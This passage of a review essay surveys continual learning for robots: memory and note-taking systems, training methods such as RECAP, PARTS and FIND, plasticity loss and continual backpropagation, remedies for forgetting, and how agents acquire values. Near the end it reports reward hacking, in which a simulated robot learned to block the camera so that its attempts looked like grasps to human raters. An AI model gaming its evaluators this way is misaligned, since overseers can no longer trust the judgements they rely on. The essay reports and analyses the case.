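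The benefit also depends on whether the model can work out from a record of past failures what to do differently. On three tasks with small objects, a history raised Astra from 0 to 8 successes in 9 attempts and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 from 0 to 4, while another OpenAI model, Sol 5.6, fell from 1 to 0.

People scored the finished attempts, but during each attempt the model had to judge its own actions from the images. It could learn that a grasp fails when the tips of the tongs are out of line, but the instruction set its goal. Within those limits, notes are more flexible than a single weight, because a forager with a notebook could keep both the summer and winter values of green, as long as it received some signal about the poison. Zeng and colleagues did not test months of accumulated lessons, some of which would be out of date or contradict each other.

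A robot that works all day also has to choose what to record, because at one image per second it would collect 86,400 images a day. *Learning to Live* (AgiBot Yuanzheng Research Team, 2026) proposes a system called LIFE, in which a small model checks each image for a new event or for a condition that matters to the robot's current task. LIFE stores the selected images in a memory, together with records of times, places, people and objects. It keeps the images themselves because a later question may concern a detail that the records omit. It can also write new programs to search old images and keep the successful ones as tools.

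In AgiBot's study with a real robot, the team replayed 24 hours of video that a robot had recorded, and the system answered everyday questions about it. A replay can show whether the memory contains useful evidence, but not whether a robot that acts on that memory gets better at its job. The answers also don't evaluate whether what happened was good. LIFE faces a version of the frame problem too, because the small model has to select which events to keep before anyone knows which will matter.

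Stored experience can also reduce computation. In *An LLM-Driven Closed-Loop Autonomous Learning Framework for Robots Facing Uncovered Tasks* (Su, 2026), a robot queries a language model about an unfamiliar task and then stores the working method locally. On repeated tasks, this reduced calls to the language model from 1 per task to 0.2. The average time fell by only 13%, so most of the delay evidently had other causes.

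### Adaptation by changing the weights

Amin and colleagues chose to put experience into the VLA's weights. Their method, RECAP, trains the model in batches:

1. The robot attempts a task many times. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success. It gives states that lead to failure a very low value.
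3. The system uses these predictions to estimate whether each action did better than expected, and labels it "positive" or "negative".
4. The VLA trains on all the data with these labels as an extra input. When the robot is working, it always receives the label "positive".

Suppose the value function predicts that 300 steps remain. After another 50 steps, the prediction should be 250. If it is 230, the robot is 20 steps ahead. If the box it is folding has jammed and the prediction has risen to 320, the robot is 70 steps behind. The VLA can learn from both cases because the label separates actions it should repeat from ones it should avoid, whereas plain imitation would train it to copy the actions that jammed the box.

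Amin and colleagues measured throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, because it captures both speed and reliability. On espresso making and a difficult laundry task, learning from the robot's own attempts more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except the difficult laundry. They also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours and had a robot fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

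Throughput on box assembly fell after the first round of training and reached twice its original level only after the second. Each round used 960 attempts of up to 10 minutes each, so a round could have taken up to 160 hours of robot time.

RECAP lets people directly change what the robot treats as good. In one test, raters counted a folded T-shirt as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up, which the robot often got wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without any corrections from operators, it succeeded 97% of the time. It learned this new standard only because people judged its attempts by it.

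The new skill remains in the weights after the robot is switched off, but each round of training starts from the original pretrained model and uses all the data collected so far for that task. Amin and colleagues found that this helps prevent drift, and it also limits the forgetting that repeated weight updates can cause. Keeping the skill long-term therefore depends on the company keeping the data. The published success rates cover only the tasks each model had just practised, so they don't measure how well it kept its other skills.

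Two groups have since reduced the human work by leaving the VLA frozen and training small networks to correct it. The final command is the VLA's action plus a limited correction. *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes PARTS, a system that applies corrections only where the VLA is unreliable, because the chance of completing a long task is roughly the product of the chances of completing its parts. If three steps succeed 95%, 60% and 60% of the time, the whole task succeeds 34% of the time. Raising the two weak steps to 85% would double that to 69%, while perfecting the strong step would raise it only to 36%.

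People identify the weak steps and define success for each one. Coding agents then write programs that switch the corrections on, check the result and, where possible, reset the scene. In a LEGO sorting task, the VLA had learned from larger bricks and often didn't close the gripper far enough. After 17 minutes of practice, the robot sorted 82% of the bricks in time, up from 54%. Its success rate at moving a cable from one router to another rose from 50% to 95% after 29 minutes. Those times exclude resets and pauses for training.

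Su and colleagues report that their two-armed robot's combined score rose from 32% to 61%, which is harder to interpret. The score appears to average the proportion of LEGO bricks sorted with the success rate at putting earbuds in a case. If so, the earbud success rate rose from 10% to 40%, a large improvement, though most attempts still failed.

PARTS also did better than a method that updated the VLA's own weights. With the same amount of robot time, that method performed worse than its starting model and sometimes damaged skills that had worked, such as unplugging the cable. The comparison left out the human corrections that the method normally uses, so the method may do better in practice. Still, the result is a good reason to be cautious about changing a large network based on a few failures. RL Token, a 2026 method that several of the RECAP researchers worked on, freezes the VLA and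 trains a small network to refine its actions.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, let the robot choose what to practise. Their system, FIND, has eight tasks in reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer, so the end of one task can be the start of another. A vision-language model decides which tasks are possible in the present scene. The system then chooses among them with a weight of

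1 - recent success rate

so a task with a success rate of 40% gets six times the weight of one at 90%. The vision-language model compares images from before and after each attempt to decide whether it succeeded.

Average success, as judged by people, rose from 55% to 71.9% across five runs. In one six-hour run the robot made 456 attempts, and people had to rearrange the scene 30 times, usually because an object had fallen into an awkward position. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes.

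This rule would always give an impossible task the highest weight, which Oudeyer and colleagues' measure of learning progress would not do. Fang and colleagues avoid the problem by using a fixed list of tasks on which the VLA already has some ability. A robot that chose its own tasks might choose impossible ones, so it would need a better rule.

The automatic judge agreed with people on all 100 pairs of images in a test, though its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. Such judges also depend on success being visible. In PARTS, a person had to check the labels for the earbuds, because an earbud properly in its slot looks much like one resting on top. Images from before and after an attempt might show that a cube is in the bowl, but not how hard it hit the rim.

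### Does in-context adaptation replace plasticity?

The places where a robot can store experience differ mainly in how quickly it changes and how long the change lasts.

| Where the change is stored | Example | Time needed | What judges the outcome | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent inputs | LocoFormer | seconds | only the body's sensors, with no reward | about 18 seconds, unless the evidence keeps coming |
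| Written lessons | LEXP | one action or attempt | the model, from images | until the model revises them |
| Small correcting networks | PARTS, FIND | minutes or hours of practice | programs or a vision-language model, with some human checks | until someone retrains them |
| The whole VLA | RECAP | hundreds of attempts, then retraining | people | until the next round of training |

Defenders of frozen weights can argue that in-context adaptation already does what plasticity was meant to do. Leung and colleagues' frozen LSTM barely moved their robot beetle, and they suspected that the LSTM's memory was too small. LocoFormer, which also has frozen weights but a much larger memory, copes with injuries on several real robots. The comparison isn't controlled, because Skild AI trained LocoFormer with 500 times the computation needed to train a controller for a single robot. But the result makes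 it hard to argue that a robot must change its weights to recover from an injury.

The objection that this works only within the range of the training is more convincing if "range" means the kind of task than if it means the particular bodies in the simulator. LocoFormer adapted to three-legged robots and amputated legs, although Liu and colleagues did not train it on them. But its task was always to move as commanded, and its training included many lengths of leg. Astra failed all its attempts to fold a towel or sweep up rubbish, whether or not it had a record of what had gone wrong. If the big world hypothesis is right, there will always be situations of this sort that no training covered.

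However, the studies of weight updates don't show that such updates solve this problem, because the robots improved skills they already had. The weak steps in PARTS succeeded more than 25% of the time before any practice, and FIND requires some initial ability at every task. Most of the rescues in FIND's six-hour run followed failures that left objects in positions the training data covered poorly. To show that changing the weights extends the range of tasks a robot can do, researchers would need to begin with a task on which the pretrained model always fails, even when given a full record of its attempts.

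The other objection is that the robot loses what it has learned when its memory is full. This is a serious problem for LocoFormer but a smaller one for LEXP, whose lessons can outlast the history. The most direct test of this point compared LEXP with and without stored lessons. LEXP did better with them, although the comparison covers only nine attempts on each side. For LocoFormer, a simple test would be to lock a knee, let the robot adapt, unlock the knee for a minute and lock it again. If the robot takes as long to recover the second time, it has kept nothing. A robot that had stored the three-legged gait in its weights should recover faster. Liu and colleagues don't report such a test.

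None of these studies compares a system that only takes notes with one that changes its weights after the same experience. Such a comparison should be feasible, because Zeng and colleagues and the PARTS team both used two-armed YAM robots. Both systems could start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same failed attempts to put earbuds in a case. Researchers could then test them with a different case, and again after a month of other work. If the note-taking system did as well as the other on both tests, defenders of frozen weights would have a strong case for this kind of manipulation.

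## Can a network keep learning for a lifetime?

Over a long life, an agent that learns by changing its weights can suffer from catastrophic forgetting, loss of plasticity or both, and a falling score doesn't show which. The simulated arm that got worse at pushing a cube as it kept learning, for instance, may have forgotten how to push, become unable to relearn the skill, or both. Researchers therefore need separate tests. They can measure forgetting by returning to old tasks, and plasticity by seeing how well a network learns new tasks that are no harder than its first ones.

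### Networks that stop learning

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues (2024) trained standard networks for much longer than researchers usually do. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, which form about half a million possible pairs. Each task was to tell the two classes in one pair apart, such as cats and houses. The network went through 1,200 training images 250 times, took a test on 200 new ones, and moved on to another pair. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, so a decline in test accuracy would mean that the network had become worse at learning.

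The network classified up to 88% of the test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, its accuracy had dropped at every step size tested, to about the level of a linear network or below. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports a fall from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Guessing would give 50%, so the network still learned something, but its extra layers no longer gave it much advantage over a linear network.

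In another test, a larger network learned 5 classes of small images, then 10, and so on up to 100. It kept training on the old classes so that forgetting would not affect the result. Extra classes make the task harder, so Dohare and colleagues compared the network at each stage with one trained from scratch on the same classes. Earlier training helped up to 40 classes. After that the older network fell behind, and at 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower than the new one's.

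Their experiments with a simulated ant are closest to robotics. The ant had eight motorised joints and learned to run with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method. Every 2 million steps, the researchers changed the friction between its feet and the floor. The ant ran well until the first change, then did worse and worse.

The ant also failed when the friction never changed. Its score rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every attempt. Researchers typically stop such experiments at 3 million steps, so they would have missed the collapse. A robot that took 20 steps a second would reach 3 million in 42 hours and 20 million in less than 12 days. Dohare and colleagues think both failures contributed, because the ant lost a good way of running and then could not relearn it. This could happen under constant friction because a change in the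 ant's behaviour also changes the data it learns from.

### What changes inside the network

The learning algorithm is the same on the 2,000th task as on the first, so the cause must be in the weights. They start as small random numbers, and training gradually moves them away from that state. To see what goes wrong, Dohare and colleagues used a test with 800 tasks that needed less computation. For each task, they scrambled the pixels of handwritten digits in a new way, and a network had to recognise the digits. They found three changes in the network.

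Some units became permanently inactive. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its summed input is negative. If that happens for every example, small changes to its incoming weights don't affect the error, so gradient descent doesn't change them. As with the forager that no longer approached green, the weight change is a product in which one term is zero. At one step size, up to 25% of the units were permanently inactive by the end.

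The weights also grew, which tends to slow learning because the error can become very steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. Suppose the steepness c is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. With step size α, each step leaves a fraction 1 - αc of the distance to the best value. The step size must stay below 0.02, or the weights swing further away each time in the steep direction. In the flat direction, each step then removes less than 2% of the distance, so it takes more than 34 steps to cover half of it.

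Finally, the units became less diverse. The researchers measured this by the effective rank,

effective rank = exp(-Σ p ln p)

where each p is the share of a layer's activity that lies along one independent direction (technically, a normalised singular value). If four units vary independently and equally, every share is 0.25 and the effective rank is 4. If one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 1.2, so the four units provide little more information than one.

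These changes accompany the loss of plasticity but may not fully explain it. Networks trained with dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, had about the same three measurements as networks trained the ordinary way, but lost more plasticity.

Adam, the usual method for setting the size of updates in deep reinforcement learning, also made matters worse. It divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. With the usual settings, the first average takes in 10% of each new gradient, g, and the second takes in 0.1% of its square. After a quiet period, a sudden large gradient therefore moves a weight by about

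0.1g / √(0.001g²) ≈ 3.2

step sizes. When Dohare and colleagues set both percentages to 1%, the same gradient would move it by only 0.1. The ant did much better with this setting, although it still declined as the friction kept changing.

### Continual backpropagation

A simple remedy is L2 regularisation, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero at every step. It worked well on the ImageNet pairs. But when it was strong enough to prevent the ant's decline, it kept the weights so small that the ant learned only a mediocre way of running.

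Dohare and colleagues did better with an algorithm they call continual backpropagation. Ordinary training gives a network random weights only at the start, whereas this algorithm keeps adding new ones. After each normal update, it does the following in every layer:

1. It updates a usefulness score for each unit: new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × size of activity × total size of outgoing weights.
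2. It exempts units that are younger than a set age, which ranged from 100 to 10,000 updates in these experiments.
3. It adds a tiny fraction of the number of older units, such as 1 in 100,000, to a running count. When the count passes 1, it picks the older unit with the lowest score and subtracts 1 from the count. In a layer of 512 units, this happens about once every 200 updates.
4. It gives that unit new random incoming weights, sets its outgoing weights to zero, and restarts its score and age at zero.

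Suppose one unit has an activity of 2 and outgoing weights that total 0.05, while another has an activity of 0.5 and outgoing weights that total 0.6. If these values persist, the units' scores approach 0.1 and 0.3, so the algorithm would replace the first unit even though it is more active. The new unit doesn't disturb the network at first, because its outgoing weights are zero. Those zero weights also give it a score of zero, so without the exemption the algorithm might replace it before it had learned anything.

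Continual backpropagation outperformed the other methods on the ImageNet pairs and eliminated the loss of plasticity in the 100-class test. With slight L2 regularisation, it also kept the ant running well through the changes in friction. Giving the whole network new random weights before each task is a simpler way to restore plasticity, and would have given almost the same final accuracy on the ImageNet pairs. But continual backpropagation also preserved something useful from earlier tasks. On the 5,000th task, the network trained with it reached its best accuracy after 10 passes through the images, while a completely new network needed about 125.

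The algorithm stores only a score and an age for each unit, but the score depends only on current data. A unit that matters only in winter would be inactive all summer, so the algorithm might replace it just before the forager needed it again. Dohare and colleagues say that their method doesn't address forgetting and suggest a score with a longer memory. With the ant, the results were also sensitive to how often the algorithm replaced units.

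### Do larger networks escape?

Other researchers have confirmed that plasticity declines but disagree about the best remedy. Lyle's *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) traces the decline to several independent mechanisms, so no single fix works in every case. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activity in each layer, was highly effective when combined with a pull towards smaller weights. Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation made plasticity worse, but they tested a different kind on its own. Klein's survey, *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), concludes that general regularisation often works better than more specialised methods. If so, continual backpropagation may be less necessary than its results suggest.

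The networks in these experiments were small compared with those that now control robot arms. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge tested language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding the table that represents words. (Hernandez-Garcia also co-wrote the 2024 study.) Each model trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of each. After every cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how fast it learned, and discarded the copy.

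At first, the larger models got better at learning Vietnamese, presumably because the other languages helped. Eventually they all got worse. The decline started after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in one with 83 million parameters. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted the formula

onset = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × parameters^0.8269

where the onset is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before learning begins to deteriorate. According to this formula, a model with ten times as many parameters lasts about 6.7 times as long. For a billion parameters, it gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. That is an extrapolation to three times the size of their largest model, but it fits a finding they cite from Springer and colleagues (2025), whose billion-parameter models did worse at fine-tuning after more than 2 trillion tokens.

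Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when the researchers mixed all eight languages throughout training, so plasticity loss doesn't require an abrupt change of task. The internal measurements were less consistent than in the earlier study. More than 95% of the units in one layer of a 53-million-parameter model were nearly inactive, but in the 12-million-parameter model, the proportion of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle while its learning continued to deteriorate.

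Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that scale alone cannot prevent the loss. This is probably right for a machine that learns forever, but a robot may only have to last ten years. The effect was also relatively small, and a model is at its best when the loss begins, so it can still learn well for some time afterwards. Companies that retrain their robots in batches can avoid much of the problem by starting from the original pretrained model each time, as Amin and colleagues did with their espresso robot. A robot that updates its own weights at every step doesn't restart this way, and it goes through far more updates.

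### Remedies for forgetting

A robot trained with continual backpropagation might stay able to learn for years and still forget the skills it had in its first month. The most reliable remedy for forgetting so far is replay, storing some old examples and mixing them with new ones during training. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026), Zhu, Hong and colleagues tested replay on physical robot arms. They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter VLA on five tasks in turn, from stacking bowls to pushing a box, with 500 demonstrations of each. They scored the robot out of 100, with partial credit for completing some of the steps.

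Without replay, the robot scored 85 on the last task but 20, 0, 20 and 32 on the four before it. With replay, it scored at least 95 on all five. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulation. The table shows the average number of percentage points the models lost on earlier tasks. A negative number means they improved.

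| Model and setting | No remedy | Protecting important weights | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated arm | 70 | 61 | -1 |
| GR00T N1.5, simulated arm | 75 | 77 | 0 |
| π0.5, one physical arm | 81 | not tested | -1.5 |
| π0.5, two physical arms | 69 | not tested | -2 |

(The simulated tests count only complete successes and average the loss over all later stages of training, so the rows are not exactly comparable.)

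Computation is a bigger problem for replay than storage. The 4,000 demonstrations that Zhu and colleagues collected take up 35 gigabytes, and by the procedure in their appendix the robot with one arm kept only 100 at a time, or less than a gigabyte. Keeping a tenth as many worked almost as well. But training with replay took a quarter more steps, and they used eight data-centre processors, which draw far more than the 20 watts that Oak Lab aims for. Each task also gets fewer stored demonstrations as the robot learns more tasks. If it can store 100 in total, it can keep 20 of each task after five tasks but only one of each after 100. In the simulated study, pretrained models that stored 2% of the old data lost 10 to 20 points, and with 0.2% they forgot almost everything.

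Replay also has to be tuned. When only 5% of the training batches contained old examples, the physical robot still lost 21 points, and when half of them did, it learned new tasks less well. The best setting for five tasks, 20%, failed when Zhu and colleagues alternated one-arm and two-arm tasks, ten in all, because learning with one arm damaged the skills that used both. They raised the share to 30% and replayed two-arm examples twice as often as the others, which cut the average loss to 2.7 points. A robot on its own would have to notice such a problem and find the right setting.

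Protecting important weights avoids storing old examples. The best-known method adds a penalty to the training error:

penalty = strength × Σ importance × (weight - old weight)²

A weight's importance is an estimate of how much earlier tasks depend on it. Storing the old values and importances of 2.7 billion weights would take about 11 gigabytes at two bytes per number, far more than storing the demonstrations. Even with enough storage, the method may fail. If the forager's weight from "green" to "approach" should be 0.5 in summer and -0.5 in winter, and both seasons count equally, the best compromise is 0, which suits neither season.

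A designer can prevent overwriting altogether by giving each task separate weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the main network and adds a correction made from two thin tables of numbers. A layer with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs has 4 million weights, but a correction with 8 columns in one table and 8 rows in the other needs only

2 × 2,000 × 8 = 32,000 numbers

The storage still grows with every task, and the robot must work out which correction to apply. If it keeps the corrections separate, practising one task doesn't improve the others. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) uses LoRA with reinforcement learning on the robot's own attempts. Zhu and colleagues summarise it as overcoming forgetting while training on one task after another, but they object that such studies calculate the range of the robot's movements from all the tasks in advance, which a robot in use could not do.

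The brain seems to combine fast and slow memory. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that overlap little, while the neocortex changes its connections gradually. Google's Titans design is similar in that a small memory module updates its weights when something surprising happens, while the main network stays frozen. A robot could learn this way during the day with little computation. But the small module will eventually fill up, and the robot will then have to discard memories or transfer them to the main network. The transfer would again require replay, though the robot could do that while charging.

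A forgotten skill may also be easier to recover than one would expect from the scores. In the simulated study, a few more training steps on an old task restored performance. So a robot might keep a handful of examples for each skill and practise briefly before using that skill, as long as it has time.

### A growing knowledge space

Meng, Bing and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving and combining knowledge in robotic lifelong reinforcement learning*, combined several of these ideas in a system called LEGION. A simulated robot arm learned ten tasks one after another, such as pushing an object, opening a door and closing a window, with a million steps for each. LEGION has three main parts:

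- An encoder turns the robot's observations and a description such as "press the button" into a point in an abstract space.
- A statistical model groups these points into clusters, which roughly correspond to tasks. It adds a cluster when new points fit the existing ones badly and can merge two that are alike, so nobody has to specify the number of tasks in advance.
- A single network chooses the movements, using the point as well as the observations.

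After all ten tasks, the average success rate was 84%, compared with 94% when the system trained on all of them together. Meng and colleagues report an average forgetting score of 0.00, but success on individual tasks changed substantially in both directions. Success at unplugging a peg fell from 100% to 60%, and success at pushing and at pressing a button each fell by 20 points. Success at closing a drawer rose from 60% to 100%, which offset much of these losses. Each task's success rate comes from about five trials, so a single failure changes it by about 20 points.

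Three other replay methods did much worse. One that stored all past experience stayed at about 20%. Replay had near-perfect results on physical arms, perhaps because those robots started from a large pretrained model and learned from demonstrations. The other methods also had no encoder to infer the current task, so the comparison doesn't show how much the clusters contributed.

In a more demanding test, the robot went through five tasks three times, with room to store data from only three of them. When it returned to the target-reaching task, it succeeded 30 to 40% of the time at the first check. It had forgotten a good deal, but it relearned faster. Averaged over all five tasks, the success rate during training was 12 percentage points higher in the second round than in the first, and 21 points higher in the third. The robot showed no sign of losing plasticity over these 15 million steps.

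Meng and colleagues then transferred the network to a physical arm, where it cleared a table by combining seven of its skills in different orders. The weights were frozen by then, so the physical robot used skills learned in simulation and learned nothing new. It relied on printed markers to locate objects. At the real arm's rate of 20 steps a second, learning the original ten tasks would have taken almost six days of continuous practice.

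### How hard is the problem?

Sutton thinks forgetting can be fixed if each weight has its own step size and the network keeps gaining new units. Some researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are also optimistic. The publication Transformer reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be less difficult than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, and that robotics would soon progress much faster than people expect.

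The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Others consider the dispute less important than it sounds. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, for example, expects larger models with more context to become indistinguishable from systems that learn as people do.

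Lambert and Sutton disagree partly because they mean different things by a solution. Lambert would accept a model that behaves as if it had learned, whether or not its weights change. By that standard, the frozen model that controlled two robot arms and wrote down lessons about its tongs was a small step towards a solution. For Sutton, the network itself has to keep learning.

The 2026 results on forgetting are encouraging, at least for large pretrained models that keep some old data and train in a data centre. But the longest sequence on physical arms had only ten tasks, and Dohare and colleagues found that plasticity loss may not appear over so few tasks. The language models that trained for longer did lose plasticity. The deadline for Douglas's prediction is not until the end of the year, but none of these studies comes close to showing that a robot can learn on its own for a lifetime.

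To answer this question for embodied agents, researchers would need to run several robots for perhaps a year on hundreds of tasks, with fixed limits on storage and power and no signal when the task changes. Every month they could copy a robot's current network and train the copy on a new task, then give a copy from the first day the same task and the same amount of practice. If the recent copy learned more slowly or reached a lower success rate, the network would have lost plasticity. The researchers would also retest skills the robot had not used for months, before it could practise them again. To reliably detect a fall in success from 90% to 80%, they would need about 200 attempts before the months of disuse and 200 after, which they could spread over many tasks.

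Another robot with frozen weights and written notes should go through the same year. If the frozen robot did equally well, designers could leave the weights alone and avoid both failures. If the learning robot did better, and still learned new tasks as fast as the first-day copy without losing old skills, Sutton's optimism would be justified. But if the learning robot managed this only because engineers kept adjusting its replay settings, it would still depend on a form of reprogramming.

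## Where do the agent's values come from, and do they hold?

A network that could learn for a lifetime without forgetting would still need a way to tell good from bad. Reward functions written by hand are often wrong, as the studies of driving and of the hungry, thirsty agent showed. Designers can instead let evolution find the values, infer them from people's behaviour and judgements, or let the agent choose some of its own goals.

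### Values from evolution

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether simulated creatures could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. The creatures live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to escape and trees to hide in, and each inherits two small networks. The action network chooses moves and changes through experience. The evaluation network turns what the creature senses into a single number for how good its situation is, and its weights stay fixed for life. If a step towards a plant raises that number from 0.4 to 0.6, the creature becomes more likely to repeat the move, and if the number falls, it becomes less likely to. Nobody programs the creatures to value plants, but those whose evaluation networks give plants low scores learn to avoid them and starve.

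Ackley and Littman found that evolution and learning together were more successful at producing surviving populations than either alone, but they published no statistics. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulation and ran 4,000 trials with each kind of creature. A trial ended when the last creature died or after 2,000 steps.

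| Creatures | Average survival of the population | Populations alive after 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 steps | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 steps | 8.7% |
| Fixed random weights | 905 steps | 3.3% |
| Random walk | 864 steps | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 837 steps | 2.3% |

Creatures that both evolved and learned did best again, but those that only learned did almost as well. The learning-only creatures inherited nothing, so selection could not have shaped their evaluation networks. Inherited values and reflexes together added only about 60 steps, less than one might expect. Perhaps learning from even a poor evaluation stops a creature from repeating the same useless move. Creatures that evolved without learning did worse than those that wandered at random.

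The form of the controller mattered at least as much. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo tried short lists of soft rules ("if this, do that, otherwise try the next rule") instead of networks. Agents with rule lists and learning alone survived for 1,149 steps on average, longer than agents whose networks both learned and evolved. Adding evolution to the rule lists raised the average to 1,277 steps. The 2,000-step limit may also be too short for evolution to show its full benefit. Ackley and Littman followed one successful population far beyond their original time limit.

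Values that suit the individual can also work against the population. In a simulation by Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008), agents decided for themselves whether to mate. When they learned from a reward based on energy, they lost interest in mating, which evolution depends on. It was the researchers who noticed the missing value and added a reward for mating itself. Learning then kept imperfect agents alive in conditions where evolution alone led to extinction.

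### The best reward may differ from the designer's goal

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested whether a designer who knows exactly what success means should use that measure as the agent's reward. They defined a measure of fitness separately from the reward, then searched for the reward function that gave a learning agent the highest average fitness across many environments.

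One of their test environments is the original of the task that Booth and colleagues later gave to their participants. Fitness here is the number of steps without hunger, so drinking earns none, although the agent can't eat while thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and this one did best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | -0.05 | -0.01 |
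| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent therefore loses 0.04 more per step when it is also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-only reward function included such a penalty for thirst. The penalty helps because the agent must drink first and can eat only many steps later, and the penalty gives it a signal as soon as it drinks. The penalty must also be small. Under some of the other reward functions, the agent was thirsty far less often but ate too little, because avoiding thirst became an end in itself.

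An agent that got 1 point for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suspect this is because its estimates all started close to zero. When every step before the first meal earns exactly 0, no action looks better than any other. If the agent instead loses points for being hungry, each action it tries soon looks slightly worse than the ones it hasn't tried, so it explores.

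Booth and colleagues, using different learning algorithms, found that the same simple reward worked well on their version of the task. The two results are compatible if a good reward depends on the learner as well as the task. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues treat the difference as a way to compensate for an agent's limited computing power. An agent with unlimited time to explore and calculate would not need a reward for drinking. A reward that suits a lifelong learner at the start may no longer suit it after a year.

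The second environment had two boxes with food in them. In one version, the food appeared only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward function still penalised hunger slightly less when a box was half open (-0.01 instead of -0.05), so the agent practised opening boxes for 10,000 steps before this was useful, and already knew how to open them when the food appeared. Unlike the Playground experiment with the toy dog, this one included a later task in which the results of play were useful.

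But the search could only find this reward because boxes contained food in every simulated lifetime. If boxes in the real world held traps instead, the agent would still have spent its youth learning to open them. Singh and colleagues also wrote the fitness function themselves. With their method, the designer doesn't have to work out which intermediate things to reward, but must still define success and choose which worlds the agent should be ready for.

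### Values from people

People often recognise good behaviour more easily than they can describe it, and there are several ways for a robot to learn from this.

A robot can watch demonstrations and look for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would be nearly the best choice. Suppose someone carrying coffee walks 8 metres around a rug instead of 6 metres across it. Crossing the rug must then be at least as bad as walking 2 extra metres, but it could be a thousand times worse, and the robot would have to guess. If the same person crosses the rug when the detour is 10 metres longer, the robot can infer that crossing is no worse than walking those 10 extra metres.

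It can ask for comparisons. A person sees two attempts, A and B, and picks the better one. A common assumption is that

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^-(reward of A - reward of B))

A difference of 1 then means people choose A about 73% of the time, and a difference of 3 means they choose it about 95% of the time. The robot adjusts its estimated rewards until they fit the choices. Comparing is easier for people than demonstrating, since they can compare two backflips without being able to do one.

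An agent can also learn its values from corrections. If someone pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop, the robot can infer that the new path is better than the one it had planned and give more weight to whatever changed. But if the push moved the arm 20 cm further from the laptop and also raised it by 5 cm, the robot can't tell from that push alone whether the person cares about height.

A written reward function can be evidence in the same way. *Inverse Reward Design*, the source of the earlier example of Alice, Rob and the lava, assumes that Alice chose her function because it led to good behaviour in the places she had in mind. The robot then works backwards:

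P(true reward given written reward) ∝ P(written reward given true reward) × P(true reward)

Suppose Alice had only dirt and grass in mind, and wrote a reward function that gives a lower reward for crossing grass than for crossing dirt. That function would have been a bad choice if she preferred grass, so the robot can largely rule out that preference. But the function would have worked equally well on dirt and grass whether lava was worth -5, 0 or +5, so those three values remain as likely as they were before she wrote it.

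Knowing this is not enough to keep Rob out of the lava. The three values average 0, so a robot that maximises its average reward will drive straight through if a detour loses it 2 points. The method therefore makes the robot plan for the worst plausible value. Crossing the lava might lose it 5 points and the detour loses only 2, so it goes around.

I think this same caution becomes a weakness when the robot applies it every day. A robot in an open world keeps meeting things its designer did not anticipate, and it would avoid a new doormat for the same reason it would avoid lava. It would need to ask someone about the doormat and remember the answer.

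People can't judge every attempt of a robot that works all day, so researchers increasingly hand the judging to vision-language models. Even the judge in Fang and colleagues' FIND, which made no mistakes in its test, could have an error rate of about 3%. Errors of that size matter most to a beginner. If a robot succeeds in 10% of its attempts and the judge wrongly accepts 3% of its failures, then

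0.9 × 0.03 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.03) ≈ 21%

of the "successes" it learns from are failures. At a true success rate of 90%, the figure is 0.3%.

This calculation assumes that the errors are random, but a robot that learns from a judge's approval will tend to find whatever the judge gets wrong. Human judges have the same weakness. In *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people who compared its attempts.

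### Tying the robot's own goals to a purpose

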